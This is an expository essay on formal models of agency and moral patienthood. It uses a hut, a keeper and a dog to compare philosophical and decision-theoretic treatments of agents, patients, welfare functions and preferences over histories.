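So far the builder has just decided that the keeper and the neighbour are agents. Russell and Subramanian allow this, because they define an agent as any physical thing we wish to view in terms of its perceptions and actions. Reinforcement learning has no agreed alternative. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) observe in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* that the field has a standard model of an environment, the Markov decision process, but none of an agent. A particular learning method doesn't provide a general model, because it describes only one way an agent might work.

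Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, propose three criteria for being an agent: interactivity, autonomy and adaptability. An interactive system responds to a stimulus by changing its state, an autonomous one can also change its state without a stimulus, and an adaptable one can change the transition rules by which its state changes. Whether something meets these criteria depends on the level of abstraction, their term for the set of features an observer has chosen to consider.

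Whether a heater with a thermostat counts as an agent depends on what the observer chooses to record. Suppose the observer records only the room's temperature and whether the heater is on. The heater comes on when the temperature falls below 15 °C, so it is interactive. It also comes on at six every morning without any recorded stimulus, so it is autonomous. After a run of cold mornings, it starts coming on below 17 °C instead. The rule connecting the temperature to the heater has changed, so the heater is adaptable. Because it has all three properties, it is an agent at this level of abstraction.

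An engineer who can also see the heater's memory will describe it differently. The memory holds a number that has changed from 15 to 17, but the heater has followed the same rule throughout, coming on whenever the temperature is below that number. At this level only the state has changed, so the heater isn't adaptable. Adding the match to the hut's state had a similar effect, since a single rule then covered every evening.

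Floridi and Sanders also argue that something can be a moral agent without free will, mental states or responsibility. They describe morality as a threshold on the features under consideration. An agent is morally good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if any action violates it. If the threshold requires the heater to turn on below 5 °C, one failure to do so would make it evil. This is far from the ordinary meaning of "evil", but it lets them discuss the conduct of animals, companies and software without first settling whether they have minds.

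Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008), in *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, reply by comparing the user's level of abstraction with the designer's. They imagine an artificial agent controlled by a table. They argue that if the agent can't modify its table, it differs from a human being at the designer's level, so it is not a moral agent and its designer is fully responsible for what it does. Even if the agent can modify the whole table and meets Floridi and Sanders's conditions, they conclude, the designer retains strong moral responsibility.

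The reply is more convincing about responsibility than about agency. We can reasonably hold a manufacturer responsible for the results of selling a heater that adjusts its own settings. But a person described neuron by neuron might also follow rules that never change. If a fixed rule at the most detailed level disqualifies the heater as an agent, we need a reason why it wouldn't disqualify the person.

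Biologists may want a stricter definition. In *A Matter of Time* (2026), Amahury J. treats autonomy as a system's ability to regenerate the structures it depends on, and agency as its ability to anticipate events and adjust how it interacts with its surroundings accordingly. A heater can't replace its own worn parts, so it isn't autonomous in this sense. The dog in the hut probably meets both conditions, but it isn't an agent in the model because the builder has given it no actions. If the dog could push the door shut, and this mattered when comparing policies, the builder would have to include it as an agent as well as a patient.

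### Swapping agents and environments

When an environment is defined without states, agents and environments are both functions from histories to probabilities. Swapping actions and observations, as *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* does, therefore turns one into the other. In the hut example, the keeper becomes the environment and the hut becomes the agent. The hut observes whether the keeper lights the stove, and a warm night is now one of the hut's actions. The transition rule becomes the hut's policy, so after observing "light" on the first evening, the hut takes the action "warm" with probability 0.9.

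Two measures might seem to separate agents from other things. The same paper defines plasticity as a measure of how much an agent's observations influence its actions. Empowerment, an older measure that Klyubin and colleagues introduced in 2005, is how much an agent's actions influence its later observations. Both are measured in bits, where one bit is the information in a fair coin toss. A keeper who lights the stove at once, whatever she sees, has no plasticity. If she waits and then lights it only if the hut is still cold, her second action depends entirely on whether the first night was warm. The first night is warm with probability 0.3, so learning whether it was warm gives her about 0.88 bits.

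*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* speculates that something is an agent if and only if it has some plasticity and some empowerment. This excludes a machine whose output never depends on its input. But the paper also proves that the agent's plasticity equals the environment's empowerment, and that the agent's empowerment equals the environment's plasticity, so if the keeper passes the test, the hut does too. A keeper who lights the stove at once fails the test, even though her policy gives the dog the most warm nights on average of those considered so far.

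The keeper is distinct in the model because of how the builder uses her function. The builder holds the hut's probabilities fixed and compares what would happen under different policies for the keeper. A stove manufacturer might instead hold keepers' habits fixed and compare different stoves.

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that we can never say whether something is an agent without first making choices of this kind. They start from four conditions, taken largely from earlier work by Barandiaran and colleagues: an agent has a boundary separating it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. They call the choices needed to apply these conditions a reference frame.

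The boundary between agent and environment is the easiest to vary. A person feeling the way with a stick can count the stick as part of the body or as part of the surroundings. In the hut, the builder can move the matchbox from the environment into the keeper. The keeper's actions are then "deliver a flame to the stove" and "deliver none", and the environment needs only two states, cold and warm. A cold hut becomes warm with probability 0.9 if the keeper delivers a flame and 0.3 if she doesn't. Under each policy the keeper can follow, every history has the same probability as before. But the limit of one match is now a fact about the keeper, and a builder who forgets it will conclude that the keeper should deliver a flame on both evenings.

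Whether something is the source of its own actions depends on how we describe the causes. Intuitively, a bird flaps its own wings, while a wall knocked down by a wrecking ball does not act. Abel and colleagues cite work by Kenton and colleagues on finding agents in causal models, where what counts as an agent depends on which variables the model includes.

Goals are harder still, because we can attribute one to almost anything. We could say that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 °C has the goal of doing so, or that a rock has the goal of rolling downhill. To exclude such cases we need a further principle, such as a preference for simple explanations or Daniel Dennett's proposal that we should speak of goals when doing so is useful. Whether a system adapts also depends on how we describe it. The policy "light the stove if the hut is cold" responds to the temperature, but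 we can equally describe it as a single fixed rule.

Abel and colleagues argue for this philosophically, without defining a reference frame exactly or giving a formal proof. Their argument is weakest where it moves from claiming that a frame involves a choice to claiming that the choice is arbitrary. Some frames lead to better predictions than others, and the paper itself mentions predictive power as a possible basis for choosing. The paper does establish that two people can disagree about whether a thermostat is an agent while agreeing on how it works. In an environment model, the builder decides what counts as the agent by stating where the boundary is and which actions and observations cross it.

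### Agents inside their environment

A boundary of this kind is never quite accurate, because a real agent is part of the world it acts on. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares two imaginary characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees only on a screen and affects only through a controller. Nothing in the game can alter his mind. Emmy is playing "real life". Her environment contains her, so she is too small to hold a complete model of it. She is made of the same material as everything else, and she can change herself or be changed. Environment models, including the hut, represent their agents as separate from the environment, like Alexei.

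If the state fully described the world, it would include the keeper's brain, and her next action would follow from the state. The transition rule would then have no place for an action that comes from outside the state. But to choose between two actions, she has to consider what would happen if she took each of them, including the one she is not going to take.

*Embedded Agency* illustrates the problem with an agent that can take either a $5 note or a $10 note and wants only money. If the agent knows itself well enough to be certain it will take the $5, it gives taking the $10 a probability of zero. To find the expected payoff from taking the $10, it has to average over the cases in which it does so, which means dividing by that probability.

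An agent that reasons by proof can go wrong in a stranger way. Suppose it takes the $10 by default, but takes the $5 if it can prove the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get nothing". The argument has four steps:

1. If there is a proof of the statement, the agent will eventually find it and take the $5.
2. The statement is then true. The agent gets $5, and the part about the $10 is true because, in logic, an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true.
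3. The agent can work all this out, so it can prove that if the statement is provable, it is true.
4. According to a theorem by the logician Martin Löb, whenever a system can prove this about a statement, it can also prove the statement itself.

So the proof exists, and with enough time to search, the agent finds it and takes the $5.

An agent may not benefit from having some uncertainty about its own behaviour. Suppose a robot almost always turns left, and would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It can then calculate what to expect from turning right, but the consequences of having damaged circuits will dominate the answer. If the robot turns left because of this calculation, it has made a mistake. Deliberately trying each action from time to time works better, provided the agent faces similar choices often enough to learn from them.

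A partial repair is to describe the inside of the agent as well as the outside. A "Cartesian world model", named after Descartes's separation of mind and matter, gives the agent internal states of its own and connects them to the environment by four maps. A map here is a function, whose result may be uncertain. For a keeper whose internal state is either "calm" or "worried", they might work as follows:

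| Map | What it takes | What it gives | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe | the new state of the environment and the last action | an observation | the hut feels cold |
| Orient | the observation and the present internal state | the next internal state | the keeper becomes worried |
| Decide | the internal state | an action | she lights the stove |
| Execute | the state of the environment and the action | the next state of the environment | the hut becomes warm with probability 0.9 |

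The builder supplies the maps for observing, orienting and executing, and the agent chooses the map for deciding. This lets the builder model limited memory. A keeper with only two internal states can be more worried or less worried, but she can't keep track of whether the hut is warm with probability 0.63 or 0.10, as an ideal reasoner could.

The additional parts also give the agent more things to care about. The keeper may want the hut to be warm, or she may want to be calm, in which case taking a sedative would do as well as lighting the stove. She could also have preferences about the map for deciding. If she wants to be someone who always lights the stove for a cold animal, she cares about the rule she follows, and may follow it even when waiting would have better results.

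The model still has a fixed boundary between the agent and its environment. The environment can affect the keeper's internal state only through an observation, so the model has no direct way to represent a blow to the head, or cold that slows her thinking. A builder could call the blow an "observation", but then the word would no longer mean something she perceives. Her actions also can't change the map she uses to decide, so she can't train herself to decide differently. And the model doesn't solve the problem of the $5 and $10 notes, because it assumes that the agent is free to choose any map.

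It is also unclear what would happen if an agent using such a model discovered that the boundary wasn't real. It might start treating "become a different kind of agent" as an available action, or regard the whole universe as itself. Preferences stated in terms of the old boundary might then no longer make sense. People kept making decisions after learning that they were made of atoms, which is some reason for optimism.

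These difficulties matter most when the agent has to reason about itself. Someone who models the hut from outside can compare the keeper's policies without being part of the hut, and can represent many of the environment's effects on her by adding to the state. If a cold night might make her ill, the state can include her health, and waiting can be her only available action while she is in bed. The same method covers sleep, injury and death, but not damage to her judgement, which would change how she chooses among the actions she still has.

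## Deciding who is a patient

The hut's transition rule would be the same if no dog slept there. The dog is in the model because a cold night is bad for it, which makes it a patient, a being for whom histories can be better or worse, whether or not it can act. Without patients, the model would still predict the temperature but would give little reason to prefer a warm night to a cold one. Tomasik (2006), in *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism*, imagines a universe of stars and lifeless planets and finds it intuitive that nothing there matters. He also mentions deep ecologists, who may want nature left untouched even if no human is there to see it.

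### The four combinations

Being an agent and being a patient are separate properties, so something can be only an agent, only a patient, both or neither. The hut has an example of each if its stove has a simple thermostat that opens the air vent when the temperature falls below 15 °C.

| | Agent? | Patient? | What people dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeper | yes | yes | very little |
| Dog | no | yes | whether its behaviour makes it an agent; whether only persons count as patients |
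| Thermostat | yes | no | whether anything so simple is an agent; whether it has preferences that matter |
| Stove | no | no | whether having effects is enough for agency; whether damage to an object matters in itself |

Ethicists have doubted that anything could be an agent without also being a patient. *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* sets out five ways in which the classes of moral agents and moral patients could overlap. Some of these require an agent that could never be a patient, which would have to be like Aristotle's God, able to affect the world but not to be affected by it. In an environment model, agents that are not patients are ordinary, because an agent needs only a set of actions. The thermostat can have those even if nothing that happens is good or bad for it.

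The hut model gives the dog no actions, but *Artificial evil and the foundation of computer ethics* (Floridi and Sanders, 2001) counts animals as agents and describes pets as able to cause all kinds of harm without being responsible for it. Some theories, including some readings of Kant, reserve moral concern for persons or rational beings, and these might not count the dog as a patient.

Tomasik asks whether a thermostat "prefers" its set temperature, so that opening a window would frustrate it. He thinks we normally attribute preferences only to agents, especially conscious ones. But he points out that people and animals resemble very complicated thermostats, and that unless we set a minimum level of complexity, it is natural to give simple thermostats a tiny weight too. He would still rather frustrate ten million thermostats than leave one mouse shivering for 30 seconds. A builder who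 agrees can leave the thermostat out of the hut's patients, because one thermostat would never change which policy is best.

The stove meets Floridi and Sanders's definition of an agent, which includes any system that affects its environment. Their examples include floods, traffic and inflation. They also argue that computer programs and data can be patients, and prefer the word "damage" to "harm" because "harm" suggests a creature with a nervous system. On this view, a crack in the stove would be bad for the stove. But the crack would also make the hut colder for the dog and cost the keeper money. Once the model includes those effects, it is hard to identify a further loss to the stove itself.

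Part of the disagreement comes from two uses of the word "patient". For Floridi and Sanders, a patient is whatever an action affects, so when the keeper strikes her match, the stove is the patient. The builder of an environment model needs to know whose good is at stake, and a stove can be acted on without having a good of its own.

### Patients as objects that an action changes

Floridi and Sanders take their formal treatment from object-oriented programming, in which a program consists of self-contained objects. Each object has a state (its current data) and methods (the operations by which it changes and responds). An action is a series of messages from an agent to a patient, and its effect depends on the patient's methods, so the same message can damage one patient and not another. For example, a draught may leave a thin-coated dog shivering but hardly affect a thick-coated one.

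In their terms, an action is evil if it can damage a patient's welfare severely and unnecessarily, so every evil action has an actual or possible victim. The definition fits omissions poorly, because a keeper who waits sends the dog no message and the weather does the damage. They partly deal with this by counting natural evils as moral ones if people could have prevented them. An environment model doesn't need this correction, because waiting is one of the keeper's actions and has its own rows in the transition rule.

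Floridi and Sanders need an ordering to say that one state is worse than another. In *Entropy structures* (1999), they define an "entropy structure" as a set of states with a relation ≤, which we can read here as "is no worse than". Every state x must satisfy x ≤ x, and if x ≤ y and y ≤ z, then x ≤ z. "Entropy" is their name for badness, not the quantity in physics. In *Entropy-changing actions*, they call an action good if none of its possible results is worse than the state it started from, and evil if at least one is worse.

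Their notation needs a small correction. They count an action as evil if it can lead from a state x to some state x′ with x ≤ x′, but every state is no worse than itself, so an action that changes nothing would be both good and evil. The 2001 paper avoids this by requiring the later state to be strictly greater in the ordering.

Suppose we order the hut's states by temperature alone, with cold worse than warm. A warm hut stays warm and a cold hut can't get any worse, so lighting the stove and waiting are both good actions. One action is "more evil than" another if, from any given state, every result of the first is at least as bad as every result of the second. Waiting isn't more evil than lighting the stove, because the hut can end up warm after waiting and cold after lighting the stove, if the fire goes out. So the method gives no reason to light the stove, although doing so warms the hut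 with probability 0.9 rather than 0.3. But lighting the stove would count as evil if it had even a one-in-a-million chance of cooling a warm hut.

An ordering can rank two cold nights below one if the state includes the number of cold nights so far, but it can't show how much worse two are. The builder may derive the ordering from a "level function", which gives each state a number, but the definitions of good and evil depend only on which number is larger.

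### Patients in a signed relation

Lindner and Bentzen (2018), in *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*, wanted a program that could judge whether an action treats somebody merely as a means. Their model contains:

- a set of patients, which includes the agent
- actions, background facts and consequences, each of which is either true or false
- equations that determine which consequences follow
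- the goals of each action
- a relation that marks whom each action or consequence affects, with a plus for better and a minus for worse

In the hut, the relation would contain (cold night, dog, −) and (warm night, dog, +).

An action treats a patient as an end if at least one of its goals affects the patient positively and none affects the patient negatively. It treats a patient as a means if something on the causal path from the action to a goal affects the patient. A stricter reading counts as a means anyone affected by any direct consequence of the action, even a side effect. The action is permissible if everyone it treats as a means is also treated as an end.

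The two readings disagree about the trolley problem, in which an agent can divert a tram from a track with five people to a track with one. Diverting the tram is permissible on the narrower reading, because the one person's death does not help save the five. It is impermissible on the stricter reading, because diverting the tram affects that person directly and no goal benefits him.

In another example, Bob gives Alice flowers because Celia will be happy to see Alice happy. Everyone gains, but the act is impermissible unless Alice's happiness is also one of Bob's goals. A keeper who warms the dog only to please its owner would likewise be treating the dog merely as a means. As with the farmer drying onions, a utility function over histories can't distinguish this keeper from one who also cares about the dog. A builder who wants to assess motives as well as results has to record goals separately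 in the model.

The signs are much less useful for comparing results. If each night has its own variable, two cold nights give the dog two minus signs and one cold night gives it one, but no rule depends on how many there are. The basic rule permits leaving a drowning woman to die, so Lindner and Bentzen add a second rule, which is to choose a permissible action whose goals benefit the most patients. This favours lighting the stove for the dog's sake over waiting with no goal. But the second rule depends on how many patients benefit and not on how much, so it ranks lighting the stove at once and waiting a night first equally, provided that the goal of both is to warm the dog. The probability of two warm nights is 0.90 if the stove is lit at once and 0.30 if it is lit after a night's wait.

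The model also covers only a single choice and has no probabilities. A builder could list each of the keeper's policies as one action and repeat the analysis for each of the nine combinations of weather, but the model has no rule for combining the nine verdicts. Lindner and Bentzen admit that the model also fails on one of Kant's own examples, a man who neglects his talent in order to enjoy himself. Kant thought this was wrong, but enjoying life and making art both benefit the man, and the model can't otherwise distinguish them.

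### Patients with utility functions

A simpler approach is to give each patient a utility function over histories. Suppose the dog, like the lamb, gets a utility of 10 from two warm nights, 8 from one and 0 from none. Its expected utility is 0.90 × 10 + 0.03 × 8 = 9.24 if the keeper lights the stove at once, 8.04 if she waits and then lights it if the hut is still cold, and 4.68 if she never lights it. One cold night lowers the dog's utility by 2 and two lower it by 10, which no pair of signs could represent.

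These utility functions also provide a test for who belongs on the list of patients. A being is a patient in the model if its utility function gives different numbers to at least two histories. The stove's function would give every history the same number, so leaving the stove off the list doesn't change any comparison of policies. If a being that clearly can suffer has a constant function, the model's states probably leave out whatever affects it.

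Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, build the welfare of all patients into one function. Their model is a network whose nodes are the morally relevant entities and whose edges connect those that affect each other. Each node has its own state, and the welfare at one time is a sum of terms for nodes and terms for edges:

U(s) = Σ ψᵥ(sᵥ) + Σ ψᵤᵥ(sᵤ, sᵥ)

Here ψᵥ assigns a number to the state of entity v, and ψᵤᵥ assigns a number to the states of a connected pair u and v. Suppose a second dog sleeps in a neighbouring hut. Each dog contributes 5 on a warm night and 0 on a cold one, and the edge between them contributes −1 if only one is warm. The total is then 10 if both are warm, 4 if only one is, and 0 if neither is.

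An edge term can represent companionship, rivalry or unfairness, which depend on more than one patient's state, but it doesn't belong to either patient. In the example, the −1 may mean that the cold dog is jealous, that the warm dog is distressed, or that inequality is bad even if neither dog notices. This ambiguity matters if the builder wants to know how the worst-off patient fares. Kanwal and colleagues use such a measure to represent one ethical theory, but give no rule for dividing the edge terms between patients.

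Welfare over time is a discounted sum, U(s₀) + γU(s₁) + γ²U(s₂) + …, where γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a warm night worth 5 now is worth 4.5 if it comes a night later. This sum can't reproduce the first dog's values of 10, 8 and 0 if the state records only temperature and a cold night contributes nothing. If a warm second night alone is worth 8, a warm first night must be worth more than 8, so two warm nights would be worth more than 16.

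The transition rule is deterministic, and uncertainty is represented only by a probability distribution over worlds. The hut example fits this if each combination of weather over the two nights is a separate world. But Kanwal and colleagues let the agent plan for each world separately, as if the keeper knew both nights' weather in advance. They use the distribution only to average how well she does across worlds.

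Their numerical example shows why it matters how finely a builder distinguishes patients. A social network has two extremists, two moderates and one person who connects them. Its moderator can sanction either the extremists alone or the extremists and the connector. Welfare is higher when people are less polarised and agree more with their neighbours. Sanctioning all three gives higher welfare over the first few steps (−0.088 against −0.297) but lower welfare in the long run (−0.955 against −0.634), because the connector's resentment spreads to everyone. If the model merges the connector and the extremists into one unit, the moderator has to treat them alike and can't choose the better long-run policy of sanctioning only the extremists, however far ahead the moderator looks. Similarly, a builder who lists two dogs as one patient can't represent giving the only blanket to the one that is ill.

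The treatments compare as follows:

| Treatment | Degree | Time | Uncertainty | What else it records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floridi and Sanders's ordering of states | worse or better, but not by how much | before and after an action | possible results without probabilities | how a patient responds to an action |
| Lindner and Bentzen's signed relation | plus or minus only | one choice, with consequences in causal order | none | the agent's goals |
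| Utility function over histories for each patient | yes | whole histories | yes, through expected utility | how each patient fares |
| Kanwal and colleagues' welfare function | yes | discounted sum over steps | average over deterministic worlds | relationships between patients |

For a small model like the hut, a separate utility function for each patient is usually the best choice. It handles degree, time and uncertainty together, and it can depend on other patients' states if relationships matter. Comparing and adding the patients' utilities is a separate problem.

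### Finding patients in a world of cells

All of these treatments start from a list of patients that somebody has already drawn up. Oesterheld (2018), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, tries to do without one. He shares the objection that the usual models place agents outside the physical world, and adds that they take utility functions as given, when an animal's preferences result from processes in its body. So he starts with a generalised cellular automaton, a world that consists only of cells and a rule for updating them. The model itself has to identify the beings and their preferences, in six steps:

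1. **The world.** There is a set of cells C, a finite set S of values that a cell can have, and an update rule d that takes each state of the world to the next. The rule is deterministic, so the starting state fixes the whole history h.
2. **Structures.** A structure is any finite set of cells together with their values. A dog would be a structure, but so would its left ear, or its ear and a distant stone. A world with three cells contains seven non-empty structures at each step, and a world with 100 cells contains more than 10³⁰.
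3. **Possible preferences.** Every possible utility function u over whole histories is a candidate for every structure.
4. **Probable preferences.** The probability that u belongs to structure str at step i is P(u | str@i) = P(str@i | u) × P(u) / P(str@i). This is Bayes' theorem, the rule behind the keeper's update when she listened for the dog's bark.
5. **The welfare of one structure.** This is the average of all the utility functions' values for the history, weighted by those probabilities: Σᵤ P(u | str@i) u(h).
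6. **The welfare of the world.** This is the sum of step 5 over every structure and every time step.

The probability in step 4 needs an interpretation, because a pattern of cells has no "true" utility function to be uncertain about. Oesterheld treats the structure as if somebody had chosen it for a purpose. P(str@i | u) is the probability that a roughly rational chooser who wanted to maximise u would have picked this structure at this step. P(u) is the plausibility of u before we look at the structure, and he suggests making it higher for functions with short descriptions.

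For example, suppose there are two candidates for the utility function of a two-cell structure. The first equals 10 if a neighbouring cell stays "warm" and 0 if it doesn't, and its prior probability is 0.2. The second is always 0, and its prior probability is 0.8. Each cell has two possible values, so four structures could occupy this space. A chooser who wanted the neighbour warm would pick this structure with probability 0.7, while a chooser who didn't care would pick each of the four with probability 0.25. The posterior probability of the first function is then 0.2 × 0.7 / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.25) = 0.14 / 0.34, or about 0.41. In a history where the neighbour stays warm, the structure's welfare is about 4.1.

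If all four structures kept the neighbour equally warm, a chooser who wanted warmth would have no reason to favour this one. Its probability would fall to 0.25 under both candidates, and the probability of a preference for warmth would return to 0.2. This matches the intuition that we shouldn't credit things with wanting whatever would happen anyway. Physical entropy increases around almost everything, so its increase near a dog is no sign that the dog wants it. The prior P(u) guards against a different mistake, which is to credit a rock with a complicated utility function that we invented so that the rock would satisfy it perfectly.

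The method does not sort structures into patients and non-patients. Oesterheld expects that, for a meaningless structure, only constant utility functions will have a high probability, and he regards these as irrelevant to decisions. This seems to require a convention that the constant is zero. A structure with a constant utility of 5 would add 5 to every history in which it exists, which could affect comparisons between histories because they contain different structures.

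Oesterheld acknowledges several other difficulties. Nobody could carry out the calculation, even for a simulated world, because it covers all structures and all possible utility functions, and no program can compute the prior he suggests. Applying it to the real world would also require complete information about every particle. The probabilities in step 4 are only a sketch, because saying what a rational chooser would pick requires a settled theory of rational choice, which philosophers don't have.

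The sum in step 6 can also be infinite, or can change with the order of its terms. He partly solves this by subtracting one history's terms from the other's and checking whether the differences add up to a positive number. This sometimes works even when both totals are infinite. When it doesn't, the histories may be impossible to compare. He leaves aside the problem that u and 2u describe the same preferences, although 2u counts for twice as much in the total.

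Perhaps the most serious worry is that trivial structures with trivial preferences could dominate the total. A dog's cells form an enormous number of smaller structures, and the sum includes every one of them at every step where it exists. The probabilities that these structures care about anything may be small enough for this not to matter, but nobody can compute them to check. The paper is therefore more useful for showing what people assume when they list patients in the ordinary way than for producing such a list.

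### Where a patient's ranking comes from

The dog has no actions in the model, so the builder can't infer the dog's ranking of histories from a policy. Instead, someone can judge what is good for the dog, infer what it wants from evidence outside the model, or stipulate a ranking.

**Judgement by others** is the most natural source for a patient that can't say or show what it wants, such as a newborn lamb. The judge considers what the patient would experience in each history, particularly its pleasure and pain. Tomasik argues that pain matters even to a mouse that has no concept of itself and never thinks "I wish this would stop", so we can recognise that relief would be better for it.

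The main objection is that judges have a lot of freedom. Two observers may agree about every fact of a painful experience and still assign it very different numbers, and Tomasik accepts that nothing in the approach forces them to agree. Judges may also override what the patient cares about, such as a monk's preference to fast for two weeks even though it may make him less happy. Even when we have reason to doubt somebody's account of what is good for him, our own may be less accurate, and a habit of overriding people invites abuse by those in power. This last danger is smaller with a dog, which has no stated opinion to override, but its behaviour can still contradict the judge's view.

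**Inferred preferences** use that behaviour, such as a real dog moving towards a stove or scratching at a door. Oesterheld describes the general method as putting an unfamiliar organism in different surroundings and seeing what it brings about. The ranking then depends on the patient instead of the observer's taste, so two observers with the same records have less room to disagree. Tomasik also suggests that the strength of a preference could be estimated from the brain. If 55% of the neurons involved promote one action and 45% another, the net preference is a weak 10%. The preference for pulling a hand out of scalding water is much stronger, because almost all of the neurons promote it. This is a thought experiment, and nobody can yet count neurons this way for a dog deciding where to sleep.

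Behaviour can mislead, however. A dog may lie beside a stove that is leaking carbon monoxide because it can't smell the gas. Wanting and liking appear to depend on different brain systems, so an animal may pursue something it doesn't enjoy. Tomasik imagines an artificial mind in which the signal from the emotional centre is reversed on its way to the centre that controls action, so that it behaves as if it wants to suffer. He tends to favour idealised preferences, meaning what the patient would want if it were better informed and wiser, but different ways of idealising can give different answers. It is also unclear what a wiser dog would be like, and describing one again requires much judgement from the observer.

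Another problem is that common observations support only a rough ranking. If the dog chooses the warmer of two kennels on nine nights out of ten, it probably prefers warmth, but its choices don't show whether a second cold night in a row is worse than the first.

**Stipulation** means that the model's builder assigns a ranking for the purposes of the model, without claiming to have discovered it. Floridi and Sanders (1999) do this for computer systems. They hold that the contents of a computer are objective but our evaluation of them is subjective, so defining a harmful action would be circular unless somebody first said which states are better. They see it as an advantage that value judgements are confined to this ordering, because the effect of an action on it can then be proved. A reader who disagrees with the judgements can change the ordering.

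A stipulation is weak in that no evidence about the patient can show it to be wrong. This does no harm in a teaching example, such as the figures for the dog in the hut, but numbers used to decide how to treat real dogs need some support. A stipulated ranking may also be too simple for the cases it has to cover. Floridi and Sanders point out that the same person can be a proper recipient of an email in one situation and an eavesdropper in another, so the state has to record the situation.

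For a real animal, the most defensible ranking is usually based on a judgement about its welfare, checked against its behaviour, with stipulated numbers where the evidence runs out. The builder can then check whether the choice of source affects the result. Lighting the stove at once differs from waiting a night only by moving a probability of 0.60 from one warm night to two, so it is better for the dog under any utility function that ranks two warm nights above one, whichever source the numbers came from.

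A thick-coated sledge dog may be different. Suppose its keeper judges that warmth is good for it, but the dog leaves warm huts whenever it can and sleeps in the snow. If we infer from its behaviour utilities of 10 for two cold nights, 8 for one and 0 for none, never lighting the stove is best for it, with an expected utility of 6.58. Waiting a night first gives 5.74, and lighting the stove at once gives 0.94. Going by her own judgement, the keeper would rank these policies in the opposite order, so she needs to find out why the dog goes outside before she can say which policy is best for it.

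## Stating preferences over whole histories

The dog's utilities of 10, 8 and 0 depend on how warm the hut is on both nights. People often state goals more simply, as a condition they want to reach, such as a warm hut or a thousand pounds in the bank. A builder could likewise rank only a history's possible final states.

### Why the final state is not enough

A ranking of final states misses much of what the keeper does for the dog in the hut. The hut is cold at the end with probability 0.07 whether she lights the stove at once or waits a night, so anyone who cares only about how warm the hut ends up must rate the two policies equally. But the dog spends the first night in the cold with probability 0.10 if she lights the stove at once, and 0.70 if she waits.

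The final state also shows whether she still has her match, and counting the match makes the ranking worse for the dog.

| Final state | Light at once | Wait, then light if still cold |
|---|---|---|
| warm, 1 match | 0 | 0.30 |
| warm, no match | 0.93 | 0.63 |
| cold, no match | 0.07 | 0.07 |

Suppose a warm hut at the end is worth 8, a cold one is worth 0, and an unused match adds 1. Lighting the stove at once then has an expected utility of 0.93 × 8 = 7.44, and waiting has 7.44 + 0.30 = 7.74. The chance of a warm hut is the same either way, so any positive value for an unused match makes waiting better. Under the dog's own utilities, however, lighting the stove at once is better, by 9.24 to 8.04.

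The builder can repair this by adding the number of cold nights so far to the state. The final state then shows whether the dog had zero, one or two cold nights, and the builder can assign these outcomes utilities of 10, 8 and 0. In the same way, we can turn any ranking of histories into a ranking of final states if the states record enough of the past. But the count doesn't affect the temperature, so it is unnecessary for the transition rule.

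Ranking histories directly lets the builder choose states based only on what the transition rule needs. Finding the best policy still takes work, because the keeper's best action on the last evening may depend on how many cold nights the dog has had.

### Why actions belong in the history

A ranking of sequences of states would also break the tie, since "cold, then warm" and "warm, then warm" are different sequences. In the hut, this ranking would leave nothing out, because the keeper's actions can be inferred from the states. If the number of matches falls from one to none, she must have lit the stove. Over two nights, each of the nine possible histories has a different sequence of states.

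Suppose the hut belongs to a man who would like the keeper to ask before she uses his stove. He always agrees, so asking doesn't affect the fire. The builder replaces "light" with two actions, "ask and light" and "light without asking". Each uses up one match and warms a cold hut with probability 0.9. The state still consists of the temperature and the number of matches.

There are now fifteen histories but still only nine sequences of states, because the keeper uses her match in six of the sequences and can do so in two ways. For example, these two histories pass through the same states:

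- (cold, 1 match), ask and light, (warm, no match), wait, (warm, no match)
- (cold, 1 match), light without asking, (warm, no match), wait, (warm, no match)

A ranking of state sequences can't put one of these histories above the other, because both have the same sequence of states. Adding probabilities doesn't help. For every policy in which the keeper asks, there is another in which she does everything the same except ask, and the two policies give every sequence of states the same probability. They therefore have the same expected utility, whatever numbers the builder assigns to the sequences. Preferences over state sequences can't express the owner's wish, but a ranking of histories can, by placing the history with "ask and light" higher.

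The builder could instead add "asked" or "not asked" to the state. This would be natural if the owner remembers being asked and behaves differently later. It is more awkward for something like a broken promise that nobody discovers, which may not affect what happens next. The state would then include the broken promise only so that the ranking could refer to it.

### Simpler rankings as special cases

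Nothing is lost by choosing histories, because anyone who cares only about final states can say so in a ranking of histories. If final(h) is the last state of history h, the ranking is:

h is at least as good as h′ if and only if final(h) is at least as good as final(h′)

A ranking of final states lets us rank every pair of histories by comparing only how they end. Similarly, a ranking of state sequences gives a ranking of histories if we ignore the actions. But we can reduce a ranking of histories to a ranking of final states only if it treats all histories with the same final state as equally good.

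In the hut without the asking, the four possible final states can be ranked in 75 ways, counting ties. The nine histories can be ranked in 7,087,261 ways, including the 75 that depend only on the final state. Preferences over histories can be criticized for permitting too much, which is a reason to check the finished utility function, but not to leave out the first night or the asking at the start.

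### Judging each step

A builder can also score each step of a history and combine the scores, which is a middle option between ranking final states and ranking whole histories. Barez and Torr do this in *Measuring Value Alignment* (2023) to measure how well a rule of conduct serves a value such as safety. Their paths include actions, but they score a path by the average change in preference from each state to the next, so two paths that differ only in whether the keeper asks would get the same score.

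The method may also bring back the tie between final states. In the self-driving car example, moving from a safe state to an unsafe one lowers the preference by 0.2, and moving from there to an accident lowers it by another 0.4. If each change is the difference between two states' scores, the changes along a path add up to the last state's score minus the first's. If warm scores 1 and cold scores 0, then from a cold start, "cold, then warm" gives changes of 0 and 1, while "warm, then warm" gives 1 and 0. Both average 0.5, so the dog's cold first night doesn't affect the average.

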